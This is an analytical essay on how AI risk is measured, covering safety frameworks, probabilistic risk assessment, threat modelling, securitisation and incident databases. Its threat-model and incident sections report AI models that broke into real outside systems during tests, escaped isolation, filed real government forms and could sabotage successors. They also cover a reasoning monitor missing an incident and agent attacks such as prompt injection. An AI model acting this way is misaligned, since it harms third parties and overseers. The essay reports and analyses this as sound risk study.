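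The February report does contain figures for some of the parts. This is how its evidence on known chemical and biological weapons lines up with the four inputs to the fraud calculation:

| Input in the fraud example | Anthropic's evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists were rare and caused limited casualties |
| Success rate with the model | In a two-day trial, people with the model's help scored 63% on plans to acquire a bioweapon, against 25% for people with only the internet |
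| Share of attempts that get past safeguards | Anthropic had earlier expected effective public methods of bypassing them to exist on at most one day in five to ten, and knew of none in the past six months or more |
| Loss per success | COVID-19, as a comparison, cost trillions of dollars and caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths |

The trial shows how little a test score can reveal about risk. The participants wrote plans, and all those who had the model's help still made critical errors. The 63% is a mark from graders using a detailed scoring guide, so it does not mean that 63% of attacks would succeed. Anthropic writes that it is "hard to translate" such results into real help for an attacker over several months, because the company doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and testers have to use safe substitutes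 for the dangerous tasks.

In the trial, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied the participants' scores by about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research is less convincing. The danger is that AI could do the work of whole research teams and speed up progress faster than people can handle. Anthropic would have ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought the model was more likely than not to become a replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic rated the risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"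 section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. This doesn't mean that the risk was high.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Other industries have a standard way of quantifying rare disasters. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two American risk analysts, set out its basis in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). Their definition rests on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An assessor answers them for each possible accident, and the full list of answers is the risk.

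Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard. In their example, an ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a much greater risk to someone in a rowing boat than to a passenger on a liner. Under this distinction, a capability test measures the hazard of an AI model rather than the risk.

Probabilistic risk assessment applies the three questions to a complicated system by breaking each accident into steps. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in any year, and its backup fails one time in 100 when the operators need it. The chance of losing both is:

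1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 a year

The engineers repeat this for every path they can think of and add up the results. Here, the total is reliable only if the two failures are unrelated. But one event can cause several failures, as when a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make the method work for general-purpose models, but accept that it does not transfer easily. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. The model may also develop new ways to fail, which the paper compares to a control system that rewrites its own logic while running.

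The method starts with a systematic search for hazards in what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to. Assessors then trace the paths from each hazard to harm in society, recording their evidence and assumptions at each step. Where data are missing, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

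Suppose assessors use such bands for a biological attack. They think that there is a 1% to 10% chance that someone will attempt one with a certain model this year, a 1% to 10% chance that the attacker will get past the safeguards, and a 1% to 10% chance that the attack will then succeed. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives:

1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 1,000,000

10% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 1,000

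The upper figure is a thousand times the lower one. An estimate this rough can still be enough to decide whether to go ahead, but the company needs a limit to compare it with. A company that accepts at most a 1-in-100 chance could go ahead wherever the truth lay in that range, while one with a limit of 1 in 10 million could not go ahead at all. The range leaves the decision open only if the limit falls inside it.

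### What graders found in the policies

Company policies largely lack such limits. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded the policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

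Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The graders also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
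| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Even if the companies copied one another's best practices, they would score lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, the part that deals with measurement. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

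They recommend that companies pair each level of danger with a required level of protection, and use the risk tolerance to justify the pairing. The fraud example shows why the tolerance matters. If the developer will accept an expected loss of $60 million, a model with a 3% success rate needs safeguards that stop 90 of the 100 attempts from using it. If the next model has a 6% success rate, the safeguards must stop 96:

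(96 × 1% + 4 × 6%) × $50 million = $60 million a year

Without the $60 million limit, nobody could say whether stopping 90 was still enough.

The scores call for some caution because the graders work for SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and one of them led the work behind the benchmark they used. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments existed and not how good they were, and that a policy may not match what a company does. A score of 8% is therefore evidence that a policy lacks many commitments, but it does not necessarily mean the company is dangerous. The grades also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

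In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues examined what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and compared the dangers it covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework asks for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, and allows the company's chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

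OpenAI designed the five criteria to produce a short list, so the narrow coverage is expected. OpenAI removed the "medium" label in the same version, so the point about "medium" capabilities makes more sense when applied to any model that falls just short of High. The finding about the chief executive matters most for the question of risk. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so even a careful estimate of residual risk would not bind the company. The text gives the leadership this power but doesn't show that it has ever overruled the group.

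### Should companies try to estimate probabilities?

Companies can reasonably defend measuring capability on the grounds that the probabilities of unprecedented events are poorly known. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so even a record of past attempts would be a poor guide. A company can at least test a model's abilities today and act on the result before anybody gets hurt.

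A bad estimate can also do more damage than no estimate. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. An AI company that published a figure as wrong as the managers' could reassure people who ought to be worried.

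The shuttle example also supports estimating risk. The engineers' estimate was nearly right, even though the machine had very little flight history. Because both groups had given numbers, the physicist Richard Feynman could point out that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand. He would have had much less to investigate if both had called the risk "very low".

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, agree that many quantitative methods will struggle with frontier AI, and they regard qualitative arguments as legitimate. They object that developers concentrate on whether a finished model shows dangerous capabilities. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. An AI developer should likewise keep a record of its decisions that begins before training. For biological weapons, the record would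 start by explaining why the developer could not remove all the dangerous material from the training data.

Measuring risk as probability times severity fails for the very worst outcomes. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an infinite risk, and no safeguard reduces that risk unless it removes the chance entirely. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring whoever is responsible to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

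In the fraud example, the model still adds $10 million a year to the expected loss after the safeguards. The developer should clearly add a check that halves that amount if it costs $1 million, but could refuse if it costs $500 million. A developer can apply the principle without an exact probability, but needs some idea of how much a safeguard would help, which a capability score cannot provide.

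The companies could give rough figures without claiming to know more than they do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches a range to each of its likelihood terms, defining "very unlikely", for example, as a chance of no more than 10%. Anthropic could do the same for "very low". Readers of its Risk Reports probably assume the term means a chance far below 10%, but they currently have to guess.

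## What changes when a danger is described as a threat?

An assessor can call something a hazard knowing only that it could cause harm. Benzene, for example, is a hazard to workers even if nobody intends to hurt them. To call something a threat in the usual security sense, the assessor must also say who would cause the harm, what they want, how they would do it and what they would attack.

In the hospital example, the actor is an intruder who intends to injure a patient, the means is a forged referral letter, and the target is the ordering system. The defence needed depends on the actor, even though a wrong dose would do the patient the same damage whoever caused it. The hospital could probably defend itself against a bored teenager by checking where its letters come from. It would also have to worry about its own staff and its software supplier if the actor were a foreign intelligence service.

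### Safeguards for each kind of attacker

AI companies think in terms of threats when they decide how strong their safeguards should be. Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends different protections depending on who might misuse a model or steal its weights (the files that contain the trained model).

| Danger | Whom the safeguards should stop | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
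| New chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Roughly RAND security level 4 |
| AI that automates the work of top research teams | Any users, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly RAND security level 4 |

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

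The security levels come from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The report ranks defences by the attackers they should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies, with budgets of up to about $10 million. Level 5 should withstand those agencies' top-priority operations, which might cost $1 billion. A company at level 4 could therefore still lose its model weights to a state that made stealing them a top priority.

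Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets security levels according to the type of attacker. According to a newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now applies a standard called Security Level 2+ to misuse. The standard starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

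Grading by attacker lets a company avoid paying for defences it doesn't need. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stronger security standard had to stop. It reasoned that a biological weapons disaster would most likely require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a publicly known method of bypassing the safeguards could provide this more easily than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. If so, the money is better spent on blocking such methods. But the policy leaves a gap in protection against insider theft if Anthropic has misjudged its own staff.

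The required security can also change without any change in the model. Under Anthropic's policy, developers need not treat one another as threats to their weights if they all belong to a credible safety regime. Suppose the most capable potential thieves of a model work for a foreign government, and that government joins such a regime. The developer could then protect the same weights less strictly, even though they would be just as dangerous if stolen.

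OpenAI considers attackers when it decides who may use a model. Its framework lets the company argue that a release is safe because the people with access will not misuse it, for example after identity checks. Vetting users makes sense against terrorists, but it does not stop a well-meaning biologist from following a mistaken instruction from the model and accidentally releasing a pathogen.

The companies' records of misuse also focus on actors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Each case study begins with "threat actors" who tried to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for malicious purposes. The 500 deaths in the earlier example, which followed bad advice from a chatbot, would not belong in such a report because nobody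 was trying to hurt those people.

### Does threat modelling face the wrong way?

Khlaaf argues that threat modelling is generally the wrong tool for measuring the harm an AI system might do. Threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas a safety analysis is meant to protect the surroundings from the system. The security company Trail of Bits first published the paper in March 2023, before any of the policies above, and it appeared again as a preprint in June 2026.

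One proposal Khlaaf criticises would extend bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, from security holes to harmful behaviour by AI. The organisers would have ranked the harms using DREAD, a scheme for scoring attacks by factors such as how easily someone could repeat them. Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective. They also rate individual weaknesses, so they can miss a danger that comes from the design of the whole system.

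Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful outputs from a model and then retraining it. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be more accurate, because the exercise doesn't test whether the model can fight off an attack. A company that reports extensive red teaming may therefore appear to have a kind of security it has never tested.

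Her most important point is that a system can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. Her example is a self-driving car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. The car could meet the first requirement and break the second without any attacker. In the hospital, perfect protection against the intruder would still leave 16 of the 20 wrong orders.

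The usual reply is that AI systems need both kinds of analysis, because a security failure often causes a safety failure. Ghosh and colleagues list examples for AI agents:

| Security failure | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|
| An attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads | The agent takes a dangerous action |
| An attacker corrupts the agent's memory | The agent makes unsafe decisions based on a false history |
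| An attacker uses the agent's tools to gain extra permissions | The agent reads or changes protected data |
| An attacker feeds the model a misleading input | The agent gives out harmful or false information |

They also describe failures in the opposite direction, where a badly specified goal leads to a security breach. For example, an agent looking for suppliers might negotiate too aggressively and impersonate a human without permission. Other examples involve no breach, such as an agent that cancels a doctor's appointment when a user asks it to plan an efficient day.

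The two papers agree more than they appear to. Both include security within safety and describe standard methods of scoring software vulnerabilities as inadequate for measuring harm to people. However, Ghosh and colleagues say at the end of their background chapter that they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably from then on, a habit Khlaaf wants people to drop.

Khlaaf's two directions are also hard to apply to misuse. When a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping with a weapon, the surroundings act on the system, which then acts on the surroundings. A security team may notice only the trick and a safety team only the weapon. Her objection is strongest against a company that starts with a list of attackers and never asks what could go wrong without an attacker.

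### Can an AI model be the attacker?

Anthropic's policy includes misaligned AI in its threat models. It defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", which doesn't require a human attacker. In its example, a model that helps to run an AI company sabotages the training of its successor or the evidence about its own safety.

The model is the actor here, its access to the company's systems is the means, and the successor is the target. The intention can come from people or arise by mistake, because Anthropic's wording covers a model that someone has directed towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". A flaw in the model's training could therefore be enough. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic counts AI systems among its "insiders", alongside its human employees.

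Treating a model as a possible adversary has practical advantages. Assessors can assume the worst, as they sometimes do with human attackers, instead of estimating how likely the model is to misbehave. The company can restrict what the model can access, review the code it writes and monitor its actions, as a bank does with employees it has no reason to suspect. OpenAI suggests testing such controls by having people play a hostile agent or by training one.

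Describing a danger as a threat also makes people more suspicious of the evidence, because an adversary, unlike a valve, might falsify test results. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

Treating a model as a possible adversary makes ordinary evidence hard to use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Weeks without trouble are good evidence about a machine that fails at random, but weaker evidence about an adversary, who may be waiting for a better opportunity.

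The record was also less clean than METR could have known. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test in January.

### The 2026 test incidents

That was one of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million.

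All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its new assessment found two forms of misalignment. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The second was recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even if that could do harm.

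The models went wrong in different ways. One dismissed strong signs that the systems were real and usually continued when researchers reran the episode with clearer signs. Another eventually concluded that the systems were real and stopped, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. A third recognised its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

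Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. This makes the incidents awkward to describe as threats, because an actor had the means to do damage and there were victims, but there was no sign that the actor intended to harm them. English criminal law has long had a middle category, recklessness, for people who know they are taking an unreasonable risk and take it anyway. A threat model that classifies incidents only as "malicious" or "accidental" has no good place for recklessness.

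The difference affects which safeguards work. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that looks for a hostile model hiding its intentions may be poor at spotting a model that openly explains why it considers its actions harmless.

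Treating the incidents purely as a matter of misaligned models also has drawbacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the same outside partner built all four tests, and describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Khlaaf's preferred method might have helped, because it begins by writing down the conditions in which a system can operate safely. An obvious condition to check would have been that a system without safeguards has no internet connection.

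But better isolation would not have fixed everything, because the misconfiguration let the model act on harmful tendencies it already had. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Two other incidents that summer involved different failures:

- At OpenAI, models got around controls that were meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes. Nobody had told them to target it.
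- The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Treating a model as an adversary would have been most useful at OpenAI, where the models found a way past a barrier. At Anthropic's partner, somebody needed to check that there was a barrier at all. The British test deliberately had no barrier to the internet, so it depended on the model doing only what it was permitted to do.

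OpenAI has since borrowed from both fields. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened security by restricting network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run at the frontier. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational".

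### Two governments drop the word "safety"

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and said it would study every kind of AI risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government said the renamed institute would focus on serious dangers with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

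Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the same time that the institute's work would not change. Both statements can be true only if bias had been a minor part of the work, or if "focus" left room for exceptions. The institute's later publications suggest that it left some room. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers biology and hacking, but also political persuasion and people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Neither of the last two subjects requires an attacker. The institute's report of its own test incident in August 2026 also describes a danger that doesn't require one.

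The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the centre's own remit was largely about national security. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden weaknesses and malign influence in foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

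The centre's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in autumn 2025, shows the new remit in practice. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker as agents built on leading American models, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

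That second finding is about political bias, which the British institute had said it would not focus on. The American centre measured it as possible influence by a foreign adversary. A model made equally biased by careless training would be harder to fit into the centre's remit, although its users would read the same falsehoods.

The new names do not fully explain these changes. The US administration that took office in January 2025 had its own views on AI regulation before it renamed anything. In Britain, a stronger interest in national security may have led to both the new name and the new crime team.

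### Can calling AI a threat justify exceptional measures?

Lutnick's complaint resembles an older academic theory. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how politicians can turn an issue into a security matter by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state. If the audience agrees, the politicians can justify emergency measures that would normally break the rules. Buzan and his colleagues call this securitisation, and they call an attempt that nobody accepts a "securitising move".

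The theory applies whether or not the danger is real, so a government could securitise a real epidemic or an imaginary plot. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can question and bargain over the measures.

Speakers can make a securitising move without using the word "threat" or "security". In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". The statement could count as a securitising move because it was about human survival, even though it used the word "risk". A technical paper about "threats" to a hospital's software probably would not count as one.

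Securitisation can also build support for a technology instead of restricting it. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies and researchers behind AI. Someone who warns that a rival country's AI is a threat may be arguing for more AI development at home.

To show that AI has been securitised, researchers would need to find a measure that broke the normal rules, and evidence that legislators, courts or the public accepted it because they believed survival was at stake. They would also need reason to think the measure would have failed if the danger had been described more mildly. The best test would be to have some legislators read about an AI "threat" and others read the same facts about an AI "risk", then have both groups vote on the same emergency power.

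Evidence this direct is hard to find. The renamed institutes are weak examples, since renaming gave neither one the legal power to force a company to submit a model for testing. American controls on exports of advanced AI chips are a better candidate. The Commerce Department cited national security when it introduced them in October 2022, and it did not consult the public before they took effect. But American law exempts export controls on any technology from the usual consultation, so the department did not have to persuade anyone that AI was an emergency.

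In its October 2026 policy paper, OpenAI comes close to a securitising move. It urges governments to act during a "brief period" in which defenders may have an advantage over attackers, and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason. But it asks for safety and security requirements, which governments can usually introduce through ordinary legislation.

The 2026 incidents will make the theory harder to test. If a government now takes an exceptional step, it can cite both real break-ins and frightening language, and researchers will struggle to tell which persuaded people.

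## What counts as a harm that has happened, and who records it?

Safety policies and threat models deal mostly with harm that has not happened yet. Other people record the harm AI has already done, and they disagree about what to include. Events that could have hurt somebody but didn't are the hardest to classify.

Older fields don't agree on the vocabulary either. Under American aviation rules, an "accident" involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an "incident" is a lesser event that affected safety or could have. A near-collision between two planes is therefore an incident. Under the AI definitions published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, it would not be.

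### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* came out in May 2024. Its four main terms are as follows.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident |
| AI incident | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm |
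| Serious AI incident | An AI incident that causes death or serious harm of another kind |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope |

Harm means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The same list applies to hazards and incidents, which differ only in whether the harm has occurred.

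The OECD's definition of a hazard is broader than the "event or activity" in the International AI Safety Report because it includes circumstances, which can last for years without anything happening. A dangerous model on a server could qualify. Unlike ISO/IEC Guide 51, the OECD requires that a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.

A disaster has no minimum number of deaths. A failure that killed 60 people might be a disaster on a small island with one hospital, which it could overwhelm, but only a serious incident in London.

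### A near miss and a biased hiring tool

If the hospital's system orders ten times the proper dose and a nurse notices before giving it, the order is a hazard in the OECD's terms because nobody is hurt. The other wrong orders that injure nobody are also hazards.

A recent real case is harder to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

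The applications probably wasted a little of somebody's time, which is not on the OECD's list of harms. They are a hazard only if they could plausibly have led to a harm that is on the list. Twenty blank-looking visa forms could hardly have injured anyone, but a model that submits real forms when it should be practising plausibly could, if the next form were a prescription. The classification therefore depends on whether the assessor looks at the forms or at the model's behaviour.

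Another difficulty with bias is that its victims may not know about it. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The case counts as an incident if the tool influenced even one rejection and as a hazard if it didn't, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

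The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software used by the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified applicants in all. In 2023, the company agreed to pay $365,000. One applicant had discovered the problem by reapplying with a more recent date of birth and getting an interview. If that applicant had not reapplied, the rejections would still have harmed people, but probably no database would have recorded them.

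Even a thorough investigation may not identify the victims. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a biased tool gives interviews to 30% of the men and 24% of the women:

1,000 women × (30% − 24%) = 60 missing interviews

The investigators know that about 60 of the 760 rejected women lost an interview, but not which ones. The OECD's definition can still count this as harm, because it includes breaches of anti-discrimination law and does not require a named victim.

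The definition is harder to apply to a tool that is inaccurate but unbiased. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 100 qualified people at random. They have lost as much as the 60 women, but perhaps no law protects them, and a missed job is not obviously harm to "property" or "communities". Someone who reads the definition strictly might record the biased tool but not this one.

### Who collects the cases?

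Three public collections are the best known:

- The **AI Incident Database** opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group the reports that describe the same event.
- **AIAAIC**, which stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in 2019. Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, founded it, and volunteers help to maintain it. As the name suggests, it covers public controversies as well as injuries.
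- The **OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor** started in 2023. Software searches news from around the world, picks out articles about AI harms and groups them into events.

The first two each had more than 1,000 entries by mid-2025. The OECD's monitor grows much faster because software does most of the sorting. It added hundreds of new incidents and hazards in a typical month of 2025.

These totals don't measure the same thing. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event", so the overdose that the nurse catches could count as an incident there and a hazard at the OECD. The event need only be alleged, so the editors don't establish whether it happened before adding a case, and they would have very few cases to add if they did.

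Counts for past years also change. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported 123 incidents for 2023 from the AI Incident Database. A year later it reported 233 for 2024 and gave the increase as 56%, which implies a revised count of about 149 for 2023, presumably because editors had added older cases. Comparing 233 with the original 123 would have given an increase of 89%.

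### Why can't a count of news stories give a rate?

Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of harmful events and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. News reports supply neither, because journalists write about the cases they hear of and find interesting, and nobody publishes how many times people used an AI system in a given year.

Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harmful events in one year, and newspapers report 1% of them. The next year the systems improve and cause only 8,000, but AI has become a bigger story and newspapers report 2.5%:

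10,000 × 1% = 100 reported events

8,000 × 2.5% = 200 reported events

The database shows harm doubling when it has fallen by a fifth. If people also used AI three times as much in the second year, harm per use has fallen by about 73%. It is just as easy to miss a rise in harm. Reporters get bored of ordinary deepfakes, so the count could stay flat while the number of victims rises.

Aviation can calculate accident rates because operators must report accidents and airlines log their flying hours. Pilots and controllers can also voluntarily report safety problems, including near misses, to a confidential system run by NASA, but NASA warns readers not to use the number of reports to infer how common a problem is. The reports are valuable because they show how things go wrong. AI incident databases are useful for the same reason. A hospital about to buy an ordering system would learn a lot from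 ten detailed accounts of wrong doses, even if it couldn't tell whether ten was many.

### Lists of harms and lists of risks

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a framework in 2023, developed partly to classify cases in the AI Incident Database. For a case to count as AI harm, the framework requires an AI system, someone or something that suffered, a harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. It separates tangible harms, such as injury or lost money, from intangible ones, such as unequal treatment. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that might occur.

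AIAAIC's taxonomy (Abercrombie, Pownall and others, 2024) is organised around what people experience and has nine broad types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. If a biased tool rejects a woman, her case might appear under human rights, financial and psychological harm at once. An analyst using CSET's framework would ask whether she lost money, which is a tangible harm, and whether evidence connects the loss to the software. CSET's categories are therefore more useful for investigating the case, while AIAAIC's are more useful for recording how the rejection affected her.

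The MIT AI Risk Repository looks similar, but it collects risks described in published documents. It started in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 existing classifications and had passed 1,600 by 2025. An entry might be a harm that thousands of people have suffered or something that a philosopher considered possible. The repository sorts risks by timing, meaning whether they arise before or after a system goes into use, but it doesn't show whether anything has gone wrong yet.

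The repository's 1,600 entries therefore can't be compared with the 1,000 or so cases in an incident database. If fifty papers discuss AI escaping human control, that is evidence of how much researchers think about it, but very weak evidence of how likely it is. The repository is useful for checking whether a company's policy has left something out, as Coggins and colleagues did with OpenAI's framework.

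### Does the word "risk" let companies avoid accountability?

*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, March 2025) argues that talk of risk instead of harm "allows corporations to deflect accountability" for what their systems have already done. A company can appear responsible by discussing speculative dangers while changing nothing about a product that is hurting people now. A *Nature* editorial made a related complaint earlier, in June 2023, calling on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks, such as biased decisions by public bodies.

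Both writers are connected with AIAAIC, which Pownall founded, so they have an interest in harms getting more attention. They may still be right, and they know the harm taxonomies better than most.

Their definitions are odd, however. They define harms as damage or loss that has already occurred, and risks as "negative impacts that will occur", which treats the impacts as certain and leaves no probability to estimate. They also describe a hazard as "a form of future threat", whereas under ISO/IEC Guide 51 an unguarded saw is already a hazard.

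In standard usage, a risk is a risk of some harm, so "harm" has to cover things that haven't happened. Suppose a hospital's system injured a patient last year, and there is a risk that it will injure another this year. Neither fact excuses the other, and the hospital can accurately report both. It would be dishonest to mention the risk and leave out the injury.

Several of Pownall and Kanayama's examples also count against the charge that companies avoid the word "harm". They criticise a Microsoft taxonomy for listing "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell for listing security breaches as one. Their point about terminology is fair, since a missing fail-safe injures nobody until something fails. But these examples use "harm" too freely, and a company trying to avoid the word would not apply it to a missing fail-safe. Their complaint that the International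 AI Safety Report described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as one of hazards fits the charge better, although the Report's writers were not a company.

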